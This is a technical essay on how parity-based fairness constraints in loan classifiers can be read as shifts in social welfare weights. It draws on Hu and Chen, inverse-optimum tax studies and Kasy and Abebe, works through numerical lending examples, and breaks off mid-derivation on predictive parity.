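# Fairness constraints in machine learning as shifts in social welfare weights

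## What parity constraints and welfare weights are

Banks and employers use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan or an interview. The program that makes or recommends the decision is a classifier, which uses patterns in past data to sort people into two classes, such as approve and reject. Its decisions can affect social groups very differently, and computer scientists have responded with fairness constraints. Most of these are parity constraints, which require some statistic of the classifier's decisions, such as the approval rate, to be equal or nearly equal across groups.

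Welfare economics, which judges policies by their effects on people's well-being, instead evaluates such decisions by asking how much each person gains or loses and how much that gain or loss should count. It expresses the second as a welfare weight, the amount that one more unit of a person's utility adds to the welfare of society as a whole.

Hu and Chen (2018) connected these two ideas in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*. They argued that one can describe a trained classifier's decisions as the choices of a social planner with particular welfare weights, and that adding a parity constraint shifts those weights among individuals and groups.

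### Classifiers and parity constraints

Training starts from records of past cases. For a lender, each record holds a past borrower's features x (income, debts and so on), a group label z, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad each prediction is. Training is a search through a family of candidate rules for the rule h with the smallest total loss on the records:

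h* = argmin Σ ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

The obvious loss is the number of mistakes. That number is hard to minimise computationally, so practitioners usually substitute a loss that is easier to minimise, such as the hinge loss, which also penalises correct predictions with a narrow margin.

The rule gives each applicant a score, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off (ŷ = 1) and rejects everyone below it (ŷ = 0). Hu and Chen work mainly with linear support vector machines, in which the score is a weighted sum of the applicant's features plus a constant and the cut-off is zero. Geometrically, the cut-off is a flat boundary, and the score measures how far an applicant lies from it and on which side. The training objective doesn't refer to groups, so if the rule with the lowest loss approves 60% of men and 35% of women, training returns that rule.

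A parity constraint adds a condition that the rule must meet. To state this condition generally, Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, average a measure of the classifier's performance over the relevant members of each group and require the two averages to differ by no more than a tolerance ε. A smaller ε makes the constraint stricter, and an ε of zero requires the averages to be equal.

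Three parity constraints matter most here. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and that 60 in A would repay it but only 30 in B would.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(ŷ = 1 | z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = B). A lender that approves 50 applicants from A must approve 50 from B.
- Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among the qualified: P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = B). A lender that approves 48 of the 60 good payers in A, or 80%, must approve 24 of the 30 in B.
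- Predictive parity requires equal shares of qualified people among those selected: P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z = A) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z = B). If 90% of the borrowers from A repay, 90% of the borrowers from B must repay too.

In any group, the share of approved applicants who are good payers equals the share of all applicants who are good payers, times the approval rate among good payers, divided by the overall approval rate. So when the groups repay at different rates, a lender that satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity must violate predictive parity. For example, if it approves 50 people from each group, including 80% of the good payers in each, 96% of its borrowers from A will repay but only 48% of those from B.

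Hu and Chen cite more general proofs of such conflicts by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Somebody therefore has to choose among the constraints. Loss minimisation is little help, because it shows how much each constraint reduces accuracy but not whether an unequal approval rate is worse than an unequal repayment rate.

### Welfare weights and the planner's problem

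A social welfare function is a rule that scores an allocation from the utilities of everyone affected. The form that Hu and Chen use is a weighted sum:

W = Σ w_i u_i

Here u_i is person i's utility, meaning how well off that person is, and w_i is that person's welfare weight. Only the ratios between weights affect the choice of allocation, so Hu and Chen scale the weights to add up to 1.

The planner chooses the allocation that maximises W within a budget. For example, an official with B loans to give out sets h_i to 1 (a loan) or 0 (no loan) for each applicant, to maximise Σ w_i u(x_i, h_i) subject to Σ h_i ≤ B. When the good comes in whole units, as loans do here, the official can solve this by ranking the applicants. Each applicant's selection benefit is their utility with the loan minus their utility without it. The official multiplies this benefit by the applicant's weight and gives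 out loans in order from the largest product until they run out.

Suppose a planner can give one loan to either of two applicants, and it would raise Ana's utility by 3 and Ben's by 2. With equal weights, the planner gives it to Ana. Ben gets it only if his weight is more than 1.5 times hers. The planner considers whether they will repay only if repayment or default changes someone's utility. This is the main difference from the lender, whose loss function measures prediction errors rather than people's welfare after the decision.

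Equal weights mean that a unit of utility counts the same whoever receives it, a position economists associate with Jeremy Bentham. The loans still go wherever they raise utility most, so people's shares may be unequal. With unequal weights, the planner accepts a smaller total gain to benefit certain people. At the extreme, the planner gives all the weight to whoever is worst off, a rule economists name after John Rawls.

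Much of the practical literature falls between these extremes. In *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, Ahmad and Stern (1984) weight each household by the ratio of the poorest household's spending per head to its own, raised to a power e. When e is 0, all households count equally. When e is 1, a household that spends twice as much per head as the poorest gets half the weight, and when e is 5 it gets one thirty-second. With equal weights, their figures for India in 1979–80 favoured raising the tax on cereals relative to the taxes on nearly every other group of goods. With e at 1, cereals were instead among the last goods to tax, because poor households spend a large share of their money on them.

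The same policy can look egalitarian or neutral depending on whether welfare weights apply to money or to utility. Tax economists, including Ahmad and Stern, usually apply them to an additional unit of money, so their weights also reflect the fact that a rupee does more for a poor household than for a rich one. Hu and Chen apply weights to utility and account for the value of the good in the utility function.

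The second caution is that preferences give no common scale for comparing one person's utility with another's, because they only rank a person's own options. Berg (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Taxation*, a dissertation on Norwegian tax policy, notes that the scale has to come from somewhere else, such as society's judgement of how well off each person is. Hu and Chen therefore restrict their approach to sectors such as consumer credit, where they think a government has a strong interest in fair distribution and can justifiably make comparisons between people.

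### Inferring weights from policies already in force

The planner's problem is to find the best policy for a given set of welfare weights. Economists have long solved the inverse problem as well. They assume that an existing policy is the best one available and solve for the weights that would make it so.

Taxes on goods were an early subject because rich and poor households buy different things. A government that taxes food lightly and luxuries heavily acts like a planner who gives the poor a high weight. Christiansen and Jansen (1978), in *Implicit Social Preferences in the Norwegian System of Indirect Taxation*, applied this reasoning to Norway using a 1973 survey of consumer expenditure. They estimated distributive weights for households and how the social value of extra income changes as income rises.

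Ahmad and Stern gave the method its usual name, the inverse optimum problem, and a clear procedure. For each good, they calculate how much social welfare falls when the government raises one more rupee by taxing that good. If the loss is larger for cereals than for clothing, the government could tax cereals less and clothing more, collect the same revenue and leave society better off. At an optimum, the loss must therefore be the same for every good. This gives one equation per good, and the unknowns are the households' weights.

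In Ahmad and Stern's Indian data, which covered nine groups of goods and nine groups of households, five of the nine weights came out negative, including the weight on the poorest group. Read literally, this would mean the tax system was optimal only for a planner who wanted the poorest households to have less. Ahmad and Stern concluded instead that the taxes were wasteful and reflected no defensible set of values, at least on their model of the Indian economy. They proved that either non-negative weights exist or some available change would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, in which case economists call the existing policy Pareto-dominated. They then found a change that kept revenue constant, benefited the seven poorer groups and left the two richest no worse off.

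That result matters for applying the method to classifiers because it separates two uses of an implied welfare weight. An analyst may infer that the weights are the government's actual values and use them to appraise its other decisions. Or the analyst may use them to criticize a policy by showing that it would be right only for someone with very peculiar priorities. Ahmad and Stern stress that the language is "as if" throughout. A government may not act as a single rational decision-maker, and it may be wrong about how people respond to taxes, so that odd weights reflect an error of fact. These doubts weaken the inference about the government's values much more than they weaken the criticism of its policy.

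Later economists applied the method to income taxes and to politics. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, calculated weights from the parties' detailed election proposals. Every party gave more weight to middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The weights also differed little from those in the existing tax system, which suggests that the proposals owed much to inertia as well as to any ideals. Christiansen, Jia and Thoresen (2021), in *Assessing income tax perturbations*, dropped the assumption that existing policy is optimal and asked what support for a particular reform implies about social weights. They studied Norway's income tax cuts between 2016 and 2018, which were largest at the top, and concluded that the architects of the reform were not strongly averse to inequality.

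The welfare weights an analyst infers depend on which rules the analyst assumes the planner follows, which bears on fairness constraints. Berg gives an example from Norway, where women earn less than men on average and respond more strongly to tax rates. A planner who cared only about incomes and efficiency would therefore tax the sexes differently, but Norway does not. An analyst who ignores this restraint will attribute its effects to the government's attitude to inequality, and Berg finds that this overstates how much the government cares about reducing inequality.

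### Hu and Chen's claim

Hu and Chen applied the inverse method to machine learning in the 2018 paper. They treat a positive prediction as a good, such as a loan, that the classifier gives to some people and not others. Then they ask what welfare weights would lead a planner to give it to exactly the same people. They call the result a matched allocation when the planner's choice and the classifier's output are the same. A parity constraint that changes the output also changes the weights needed to match it, and the shift is the difference between the old weights and the new ones.

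In economics textbooks, a planner's budget is fixed from outside, but Hu and Chen set it equal to the number of people the classifier selects. Their weights can therefore account for who receives the loans, but not for how many loans are made.

Hu and Chen wanted the translation because they thought researchers were comparing fairness constraints on too little information. Researchers typically weigh a constraint's fairness against the resulting loss of predictive accuracy or vendor profit. Hu and Chen object that this reduces a decision affecting many people with different interests to two dimensions.

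A lender approves 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and wants demographic parity. It could approve ten more people from B, of whom four would repay and six would default. Or it could reject ten of the people it now approves from A, of whom six would have repaid and four would have defaulted. Either change closes the gap in approval rates and adds two mistakes on net. The two policies therefore occupy the same point on a chart of accuracy against fairness, even though the first gives loans to 100 people and the second gives loans to 80 and benefits nobody in group B.

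The claim's scope and its place in the work changed between versions. It first appeared in the 2018 paper, at a workshop on fairness and accountability in machine learning in Stockholm. Hu and Chen called those results preliminary, and they covered linear support vector machines and a planner distributing loans to people with different incomes. In the 2019 preprint, Hu and Chen stated the correspondence for any loss-minimisation task and gave it a section of the main text, with a proof that suitable weights always exist under their assumptions about utility. They had added a second argument, about what happens to each group as a constraint gets stricter, and presented it as their main result.

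The conference version, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2020), opens with those effects on welfare, including the finding that a stricter constraint can leave both groups worse off. It moves the correspondence to the appendix for continuity and keeps a short overview in the discussion. The welfare findings do not depend on the correspondence, because the paper measures a group's welfare as the share of its members whom the classifier selects, which requires no welfare weights.

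## Working back from decisions to welfare weights

To find the welfare weights that would justify a lender's decisions, an analyst has to specify the rest of the planner's problem: the good being allocated, the people who count, what each of them gains from selection, and the budget. The resulting weights depend on these inputs as much as on the decisions.

### The inputs

The good is whatever a positive decision gives a person. Hu and Chen use loans and assume that everybody wants one. Some classifiers instead select people for something they don't want. American courts use a tool called Compas to score defendants' risk of reoffending, and a high score can mean more time in jail, so the good is a low score. The method is simplest when every unit of the good costs the same. If one loan uses three times as much of the budget as another, the planner has to compare weighted benefits per dollar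 lent.

Hu and Chen count only the welfare of the applicants in the data. Leaving someone out has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, which may be hard to defend for an applicant's children or people too discouraged to apply. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, criticise fairness research for looking only at the people an algorithm handles. Unequal treatment by the algorithm may offset inequality elsewhere, and an analyst who counts only applicants will miss this.

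In the 2018 paper, Hu and Chen let the selection benefit depend only on income:

Δu(x^m) = u(x^m, 1) − u(x^m, 0)

Here x^m is income, and 1 and 0 mean getting and not getting the loan. Nobody can observe utility directly, so Kasy and Abebe suggest measuring the benefit in money. They ask what sum would leave a person indifferent between the money and the loan. The weights then apply to money, as they do in most tax studies.

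Hu and Chen set the planner's budget to the number of people the classifier selects, which makes classifiers that select different numbers harder to compare. If a parity constraint raises approvals from 90 to 100, the weights before and after belong to planners with different numbers of loans to give out. Kasy and Abebe's planner instead faces a cost c for each selection and selects everyone whose weighted benefit exceeds c. If the analyst knows c, the weights can also account for how many people the lender selects.

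The method also assumes that the planner adds up weighted utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes this as the basic idea behind work on revealed welfare weights in public finance, and cites an early example from 1977, in which Christiansen inverted James Mirrlees's model of optimal taxation. If the planner cared about something else, such as keeping a promise to past customers, the formula would have no term for that concern, and the analyst would read its effects as welfare weights.

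### What the lender predicts and what the applicant gains

Analysts are most likely to get the selection benefit input wrong, because the classifier produces a number that looks like it. Kasy and Abebe distinguish merit from outcomes. Merit is what the decision-maker cares about and the algorithm tries to predict, such as a worker's productivity or a defendant's reoffending. The outcome is what the person being decided about cares about, such as income or time in jail. For a loan, merit is repayment, and the outcome is how well off the applicant ends up.

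Kasy and Abebe's decision-maker selects people to maximise

E[W · (M − c)]

where W is 1 for a person selected and 0 otherwise, M is that person's merit, and c is the cost of selecting someone. Without other constraints, the best policy is to select everyone whose predicted merit exceeds c. The outcome does not appear in this calculation.

The selection benefit, by contrast, is the difference between an applicant's outcome with the loan and their outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes happens, so the benefit is a causal effect that the analyst has to estimate. It doesn't necessarily rise with merit. An applicant who is almost certain to repay may gain almost nothing from this loan because other lenders would approve them too, while a riskier applicant may gain more because no one else will lend to them.

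Suppose an analyst overlooks the difference and uses predicted repayment as the benefit. A planner with equal weights would then lend to the people most likely to repay, so the analyst would conclude that any lender that ranks applicants by predicted repayment counts everybody equally. Kasy and Abebe make a similar criticism of predictive parity. If an employer can predict perfectly who is qualified and hires exactly those people, everyone it hires from each group is qualified, so it satisfies predictive parity however few people it hires from one of the groups.

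Merit can still affect the benefit. In the 2020 version of their paper, Hu and Chen note that a positive decision may leave a person worse off if it is a mistake, as when a borrower defaults. Suppose a loan is worth 3 to someone who repays it and −5 to someone who defaults. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. With a 60% chance, the expected benefit is −0.2, and the applicant would be better off being refused.

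### Weights that follow the score

With these inputs, the analyst can solve for the weights. Hu and Chen's first method, given in Theorem 3.1 of their 2018 paper, uses the classifier's scores as well as its decisions.

The planner gives out loans in order of weight times benefit, w_i Δu_i, and the classifier gives them out in order of score, h_i. If the two orders are the same and the planner has as many loans as the classifier gave out, both select the same people.

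Hu and Chen therefore require w_i Δu_i to rise whenever the score rises. They also require it to be equal for any two applicants with the same score, whatever their incomes. Together these conditions mean that the weighted benefit depends only on the score:

w_i Δu_i = f(h_i)

where f is some increasing function. Dividing by the benefit gives the weights:

w_i = f(h_i) / Δu_i

Hu and Chen write each applicant's welfare weight as the product of f(h_i) and k/Δu_i, where k is a positive constant that sets the scale. Refused applicants have negative scores, so f must also map every score to a positive number to avoid negative weights.

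If a loan raises everyone's utility by the same amount, the weights depend on the score alone. Economists more often assume that extra money matters less to people who already have more. The benefit then falls as income rises, and dividing by a smaller benefit gives a larger weight. Suppose utility is the logarithm of income and a loan is worth an extra $10,000. The loan adds about 0.41 to the utility of an applicant with $20,000 and about 0.12 to that of an applicant with $80,000. If the two have the same score, the planner must be indifferent between them, so the richer applicant's weight must be about 3.4 times the poorer one's.

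In this sense, a score-based rule implies extra weight on the rich. The rule doesn't account for a poorer applicant's larger gain, and a planner would ignore that gain only if richer people's utility counted for more. The implied weight on the rich is even greater when richer applicants also score higher. If f is twice as large at the richer applicant's score, the ratio of weights rises to almost seven. Hu and Chen point out that such large ratios make no difference to who gets a loan, but would matter a great deal if a planner used the same weights to divide something like money.

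The conclusion depends on the assumed utility function, which the classifier's data cannot confirm. If default harms poor borrowers more, their expected benefit from a loan may be smaller than rich borrowers', and the same scores would then imply extra weight on the poor. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a programme that prioritises poor households. This priority is consistent with a higher weight on the poor if everyone benefits equally, equal weights if the poor benefit more, and a higher weight on the rich if the poor benefit much more.

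Theorem 3.1 also requires the planner to follow the lender's whole ranking, but to reproduce the lender's decisions, the planner only has to rank every approved applicant above every refused one. The order among the approved doesn't matter, because they all get loans. Hu and Chen therefore assume that the lender's scores express social priorities even where they don't change who gets a loan. Since f can be any increasing function, the theorem does not determine how much more weight a higher score implies.

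### Adding a fairness constraint

A lender can make an existing classifier meet a parity constraint in two ways, and Hu and Chen translate each of them into weights.

One method, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, leaves the scores unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Weights based on those scores would still produce the old decisions, so the new weights must depend on group membership. Hu and Chen account for membership by shifting, and if necessary stretching, all the scores in a group.

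Suppose a lender with a common cut-off of 0 raises it to 0.3 for group A and lowers it to −0.5 for group B. Subtracting 0.3 from every score in A and adding 0.5 to every score in B puts both cut-offs back at 0, so the planner can work from a single list again. The order of scores within each group stays the same. An applicant from A and an applicant from B with the same income and original scores of 0.1 have adjusted scores of −0.2 and 0.6, so the applicant from B has the larger weight. To get a single list, the analyst has to move each group's new cut-off to a shared point, whereas Hu and Chen describe the adjustment as moving the old cut-off to the new one.

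The lender can instead build the constraint into training and learn a new boundary. The simplest way to find the new weights is to apply Theorem 3.1 again with the new scores. Hu and Chen also offer a geometric method that starts from the old ones. The analyst finds the point on the old boundary nearest to an applicant, maps that point linearly to the new boundary, and measures the applicant's distance from the mapped point. This distance replaces the old score in the conditions on the weights. The method requires access to both classifiers, but it relates changes in the weights to how the boundary has moved in feature space. Because a distance is never negative, the analyst has to add a sign to separate the approved side from the refused side.

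Retraining can change how applicants rank within a group, whereas setting separate cut-offs for each group does not. If the new classifier relies less on postcode and more on length of employment, one applicant from group B may move ahead of another. Some members of the group that the constraint was meant to help may therefore receive lower welfare weights.

Measuring the size of the shift is harder with either method. The function f is arbitrary, so an analyst who used a steeper f for the new classifier would find larger differences between people's weights even if no decision had changed. Using the same f for both classifiers removes this problem, but the size of the shift still depends on which f the analyst chose.

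### A formula that fails for yes-or-no decisions

In the 2019 preprint, Hu and Chen appeared to remove the arbitrary function. Their Proposition 1 is the claim that suitable weights exist for any loss-minimisation task, and the proof adds that these weights are unique. Proposition 2 gives their form:

w_i = k / m_i

Here m_i is person i's marginal benefit, the utility i would gain from a very small additional amount of the good, and k is a positive constant.

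The reasoning works for a good that the planner can divide finely, such as money. If an extra dollar adds more to weighted welfare in Ana's hands than in Ben's, the planner can do better by moving a dollar from Ben to Ana. At the best division no such move helps, so w_i m_i must equal the same value k for everyone who receives something. If Ana's marginal benefit is 2 and Ben's is 1, Ben's weight must be twice Ana's. Since the weights add up to 1, Ana's is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3. A person who receives nothing has nothing to give up, so the argument shows only that their w_i m_i is no larger than k.

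When a good is divisible, people's marginal benefits indicate the welfare weights implied by the planner's choice. Each extra dollar does a person less good than the last, so someone who has received a lot has a low marginal benefit and therefore a high implied weight.

Hu and Chen then extend the result to classifiers, replacing the marginal benefit with the full benefit of being selected, Δu_i. They state that the proof still holds, but it does not, because it relies on small transfers between people, and a planner cannot transfer a small part of a yes-or-no decision. Without those transfers, the weighted benefits need not be equal.

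If they are equal anyway, each loan adds k to social welfare, whoever receives it. The planner is then indifferent between all allocations with the same number of loans. The lender's actual decisions are among the best available, but so are the results of a lottery that makes the same number of loans.

The formula also doesn't depend on the lender's decisions. A person's benefit from selection is the same whether or not the lender selects them, so the analyst could calculate every weight without knowing who got a loan. Adding a parity constraint, or any other constraint, would therefore leave the weights unchanged, but the purpose of the translation is to show how constraints shift them.

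A simpler version of this problem arises in inverse optimisation, the general study of inferring objectives from choices, because an objective that gives every option a value of zero makes every choice optimal. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) excludes this objective with a condition that fixes the objective's scale. Hu and Chen's condition that weights add up to 1 also fixes the scale and rules out setting every weight to zero. But it isn't enough here, because the weights k/Δu_i are all positive and still make every allocation of the right size optimal.

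Proposition 1's claim that suitable weights exist holds if every benefit is positive and nobody refused has the same score as somebody approved. Under those conditions, the weights f(h_i)/Δu_i from the 2018 paper make the planner strictly prefer the classifier's selection to any other of the same size. The claim that only one set of weights exists is wrong for yes-or-no decisions, though the 2020 version repeats it in its appendix.

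### The weights a decision rules out

For yes-or-no decisions, the correct result is a set of bounds on the welfare weights. An observed choice is optimal if it does at least as well as every feasible alternative, and each alternative gives one inequality. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that listing all the alternatives is generally impractical. For example, a lender choosing 50 of 100 applicants has about 10^29 possible selections. But for a weighted sum of utilities, the analyst only has to check the 2,500 swaps of one approved applicant for one refused applicant, because if none of them raises the total, no combination of swaps will.

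Kasy and Abebe state the bounds more compactly in their Corollary 2. Selecting a person adds that person's weighted benefit to social welfare and subtracts the cost c. The planner should select anyone for whom this is a gain and refuse anyone for whom it is a loss. Working backwards:

- For a person selected, the weight is at least c divided by the benefit.
- For a person refused, the weight is at most c divided by the benefit.
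- If the rule selects people of a certain type at random, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, their weight is exactly c divided by the benefit.

Kasy and Abebe write "more than" and "less than" in the first two cases. The weaker "at least" and "at most" are correct for determining whether a decision is optimal, because an indifferent planner may choose either option.

If there is a fixed budget instead of a cost, the same bounds hold with k replacing c. Everyone approved has a weighted benefit of at least k, and everyone refused has a weighted benefit of at most k. Economists would call k the multiplier on the budget. The analyst doesn't know k, so they can infer only ratios between weights from the decisions, and setting k to 1 just fixes the units.

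Suppose a lender has two loans and four applicants. It lends to Carla and David and refuses Elena and Farid.

| Applicant | Decision | Selection benefit | Weight, with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | approved | 2 | at least 0.5 |
| David | approved | 1 | at least 1 |
| Elena | refused | 4 | at most 0.25 |
| Farid | refused | 2 | at most 0.5 |

These bounds rule out equal weights. A planner who counted everybody equally would lend to Elena and to either Carla or Farid, for a total benefit of 6, while the lender's choice produces only 3. That choice is justified only if David's weight is at least four times Elena's and twice Farid's, and Carla's is at least twice Elena's. Carla and Farid may have the same weight, since they would gain the same amount and the planner could have chosen either.

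Carla and David both got loans, so we cannot use the decisions to compare their weights. The decisions also set no upper limit on the approved applicants' weights, and the refused applicants' weights could be zero. A planner who moderately favours David over Elena would make the same decisions as one who does not care about Elena at all.

The formula k/Δu_i gives weights of 0.5, 1, 0.25 and 0.5, which puts every applicant at the edge of the permitted range. Elena and Farid, whom the lender refused, then receive a third of the total weight, the largest share that fits the decisions. An analyst who reported these numbers as the lender's implied weights would be choosing the interpretation most favorable to the refused applicants.

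If the lender had instead approved Elena and Farid and refused Carla and David, the formula would give the same four weights, even though the bounds would change direction. Elena's weight would be at least 0.25 and Farid's at least 0.5, while Carla's would be at most 0.5 and David's at most 1. Equal weights of 0.5 satisfy all four conditions, so these decisions would be consistent with counting everybody equally.

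If a loan would leave a person worse off, no positive weight can justify approving them, as long as the planner is free to leave some loans unused. If the lender approved such a person anyway, the analyst faces the same choice as Ahmad and Stern did with their negative weights on poor households. The lender may have made a mistake, or the analyst may have misjudged the benefit.

The bounds are also only as accurate as the estimated benefits, and the lender may have expected different benefits. If it believed a loan would be worth 1 to Elena rather than 4, the limit on her weight would be 1 rather than 0.25. Björkegren and colleagues accept that implied preferences can differ from a policymaker's real ones for this reason. They consider the difference useful in practice, because a policymaker who learns the true effects can change the policy.

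### Narrowing the bounds

To say more, the analyst has to restrict the weights or find more information about the lender's priorities.

In work on fairness, it is natural to require that weights depend only on a person's group. In the example, suppose Carla and David belong to group A and Elena and Farid to group B. Group A's common weight must be at least 1 to justify lending to David, and group B's must be at most 0.25 to justify refusing Elena. Every member of A therefore counts at least four times as much as every member of B. Without the restriction, Carla and Farid could have had equal weights.

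If Carla and Farid belong to the same group instead, the bounds require their common weight to be exactly 0.5. But if David and Elena make up the other group, their common weight would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.25, which is impossible. A planner who counted David and Elena equally would never have given David the loan. The restriction can therefore be inconsistent with the data.

A single welfare weight for each group usually cannot explain all of a real classifier's decisions. A lender that ranks people by predicted repayment will often approve someone with a small benefit and refuse another member of the same group with a larger one, and one such pair is enough to rule out a common weight. Björkegren and colleagues therefore add a random term to each person's contribution to welfare, to represent mistakes in the allocation or errors in measuring benefits. The inequalities implied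 by the decisions then have to hold only on the whole, and the analyst looks for the weights that make the observed decisions most likely.

Weights can depend on more than group membership, but they must not depend on every characteristic that affects benefits. Otherwise, we could find weights to fit any decision. Björkegren and colleagues therefore look for characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that a policymaker would have no reason to value in themselves. Their example is the mix of men and women in a household, which helps to predict the effects of a Mexican cash transfer programme but is unlikely to change how much the government values a child's welfare.

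A full ranking supplies more comparisons than a list of approvals. Suppose the lender ranked the applicants David, Carla, Farid, Elena. David's weighted benefit must then be at least as large as Carla's, so his weight is at least twice hers. By the same reasoning, Farid's weight is at least twice Elena's. Neither conclusion follows from the approvals alone. Björkegren and colleagues treat a yes-or-no decision as a ranking with two levels. Their method works on either kind of ranking, but tends to have less statistical power with two levels.

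A ranking still sets no upper limit on how large a higher-ranked person's weight can be relative to a lower-ranked person's. Weighted benefits of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would produce this order and make David's weight 16 times Elena's, while 100, 10, 2 and 1 would produce the same order and make it 400 times hers. We can also infer weights from a ranking only if it reflects the decision-maker's priorities. An aid agency that treats people in order of priority, and may run out of money at any point, reveals its priorities all the way down the list. But a lender's scores above the cut-off may only predict repayment.

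Having many people near the cut-off helps because their decisions bound the weights from both sides. Suppose weights and benefits change only gradually with the score. An applicant just above the cut-off has a weighted benefit of at least k, and a nearly identical applicant just below has a weighted benefit of at most k. Both weighted benefits must then be close to k, so each applicant's weight is close to k divided by their benefit. The formula from Proposition 2 is therefore approximately right for these applicants, even though the decision is yes or no. It provides no estimate for people with very high or very low scores. The analyst can estimate their weights only by assuming some pattern that relates them to the weights near the cut-off.

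A stronger assumption is that the whole welfare function belongs to a known family. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) assume that a policymaker judges outcomes by a power mean, a kind of average with a single parameter that sets how much priority the worst off receive. At one setting it is the ordinary average, and at an extreme setting only the lowest utility counts. They prove that the number of past judgements needed to learn the function grows at a manageable rate, even when the judgements contain errors. However, their method uses many comparisons between distributions of utility, while a single classifier provides only one chosen allocation to compare with the alternatives the lender rejected.

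## How a parity constraint shifts weight between groups

Hu and Chen compare the weights that fit a classifier before and after it meets a parity constraint, but the size of the shift depends on an arbitrary function of the scores. An analyst can avoid that function by starting from the constraint, which changes how much each approval is worth to the lender. The change differs between demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity. The new values determine a cut-off for each group, and the analyst can derive the groups' relative welfare weights from the cut-offs by assuming what applicants gain.

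Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 loan applicants, and the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying, p. In A these probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, so about 600 applicants would repay. In B they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, so about 400 would. The lender gains 0.5 when a borrower repays and loses 0.5 when one defaults. The lender's expected gain from approving an applicant is therefore 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or p − 0.5.

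With no constraint, the lender approves everyone above 0.5, which is 625 people in A (62.5%) and 375 in B (37.5%). The average loan is worth 0.25 in A and 0.15 in B, so the total value to the lender is 156.25 + 56.25 = 212.5.

### Demographic parity: a flat bonus and a flat charge

The standard way to find the lender's best rule under demographic parity is to write a Lagrangian, which adds the gap in approval rates to the lender's objective at a certain price. The price is the multiplier, λ, and the right price is the one at which the lender's best choice just closes the gap. If d_i is 1 when the lender approves applicant i and 0 otherwise, the Lagrangian is

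L = Σ d_i (p_i − 0.5) + λ (approval rate in B − approval rate in A)

Each approval in B raises B's rate by 1/N_B, where N_B is the number of applicants in the group, and each approval in A raises A's rate by 1/N_A. Approving applicant i therefore adds the following to L:

- in group A: p_i − 0.5 − λ/N_A
- in group B: p_i − 0.5 + λ/N_B

The lender approves everyone for whom this sum is positive. The new term lowers the sum by a fixed amount for every member of A and raises it by a fixed amount for every member of B, however likely they are to repay. The ranking within each group therefore stays the same, and only the cut-offs move.

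In the example, λ is 100, so the charge and the bonus are both 0.1. The cut-off rises to 0.6 in A and falls to 0.4 in B, and the lender approves 500 people from each group. The average loan is now worth 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, for a total of 150 + 50 = 200, which is 12.5 less than without the parity constraint.

The charge and the bonus are equal because the groups are the same size. At the new cut-offs, refusing one more person from A would lower the lender's value by 0.1, and so would approving one more person from B. If one of these lowered it by less, the lender could close the same gap with a smaller loss by doing more of it. The multiplier also implies that allowing a gap of one percentage point would raise the lender's value by about 1.

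### Equal opportunity: a higher value for good payers

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay. At the common cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 78% of these people in group A but only 61% in group B.

The lender doesn't know who the good payers are, but approving someone with repayment probability p adds p to the expected number of good payers approved. With 600 good payers in A and 400 in B, and with μ as the multiplier, approving applicant i now adds:

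- in group A: p_i (1 − μ/600) − 0.5
- in group B: p_i (1 + μ/400) − 0.5

The constraint multiplies the value of each good payer who is selected and does not change the cost of lending. Kasy and Abebe derive the same kind of term in an appendix, under the name "balance for the positive class".

In the example, μ is about 66.3, so a good payer from A counts for 0.890 and one from B for 1.166. Dividing 0.5 by these weights gives cut-offs of about 0.562 and 0.429. The lender approves 71% of good payers in each group, which means approving 547 people from A and 464 from B. The lender's value is about 206.9.

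An applicant in B with a repayment probability of 0.8 gets a bonus of about 0.13, while one with a probability of 0.2 gets about 0.03. Demographic parity would give both 0.1.

Choosing between these two constraints can also be described as deciding whom a refusal harms. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender that minimises a weighted sum of its own loss and an unfairness measure, such as the gap between the groups' average harm from its decisions. Closing that gap produces demographic parity if a refusal harms every applicant equally, and a variant of equal opportunity if it harms only those who would have repaid.

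It is only a variant because they average the cost over all members of a group rather than over its good payers. At the common cut-off in the example, the lender refuses about 131 good payers in A and 156 in B. These are 13% and 16% of each group's applicants, but 22% and 39% of its good payers. An analyst who used shares of all applicants would find a much smaller gap to close.

Valdrighi and colleagues also consider a Rawlsian measure, which counts only the cost to the worse-off group. Using it never lowers either group's approval rate, so the Lagrangian contains a bonus but no charge. If all refusals cost the same, giving this measure more weight lowers B's cut-off until it reaches 0.3, where both groups' approval rates are 62.5%. The lender then makes 1,250 loans instead of 1,000, and the lender's value falls to 187.5.

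### Predictive parity: a comparison with the average borrower

Predictive parity requires borrowers from both groups to repay at the same rate. When the lender applies the same cut-off to both groups, 75% of A's borrowers repay and 65% of B's do, because A has more applicants far above the cut-off.

Adding a borrower with repayment probability p to n borrowers whose average is m changes the average by about (p − m)/n. With ν as the multiplier, and m as the repayment rate that the groups share once the constraint holds, approving applicant i adds:

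- in group A: p_i − 0.5 − ν (p_i − m)/n_A
- in group B: p_i − 0.5 + ν (p_i − m)/n_B

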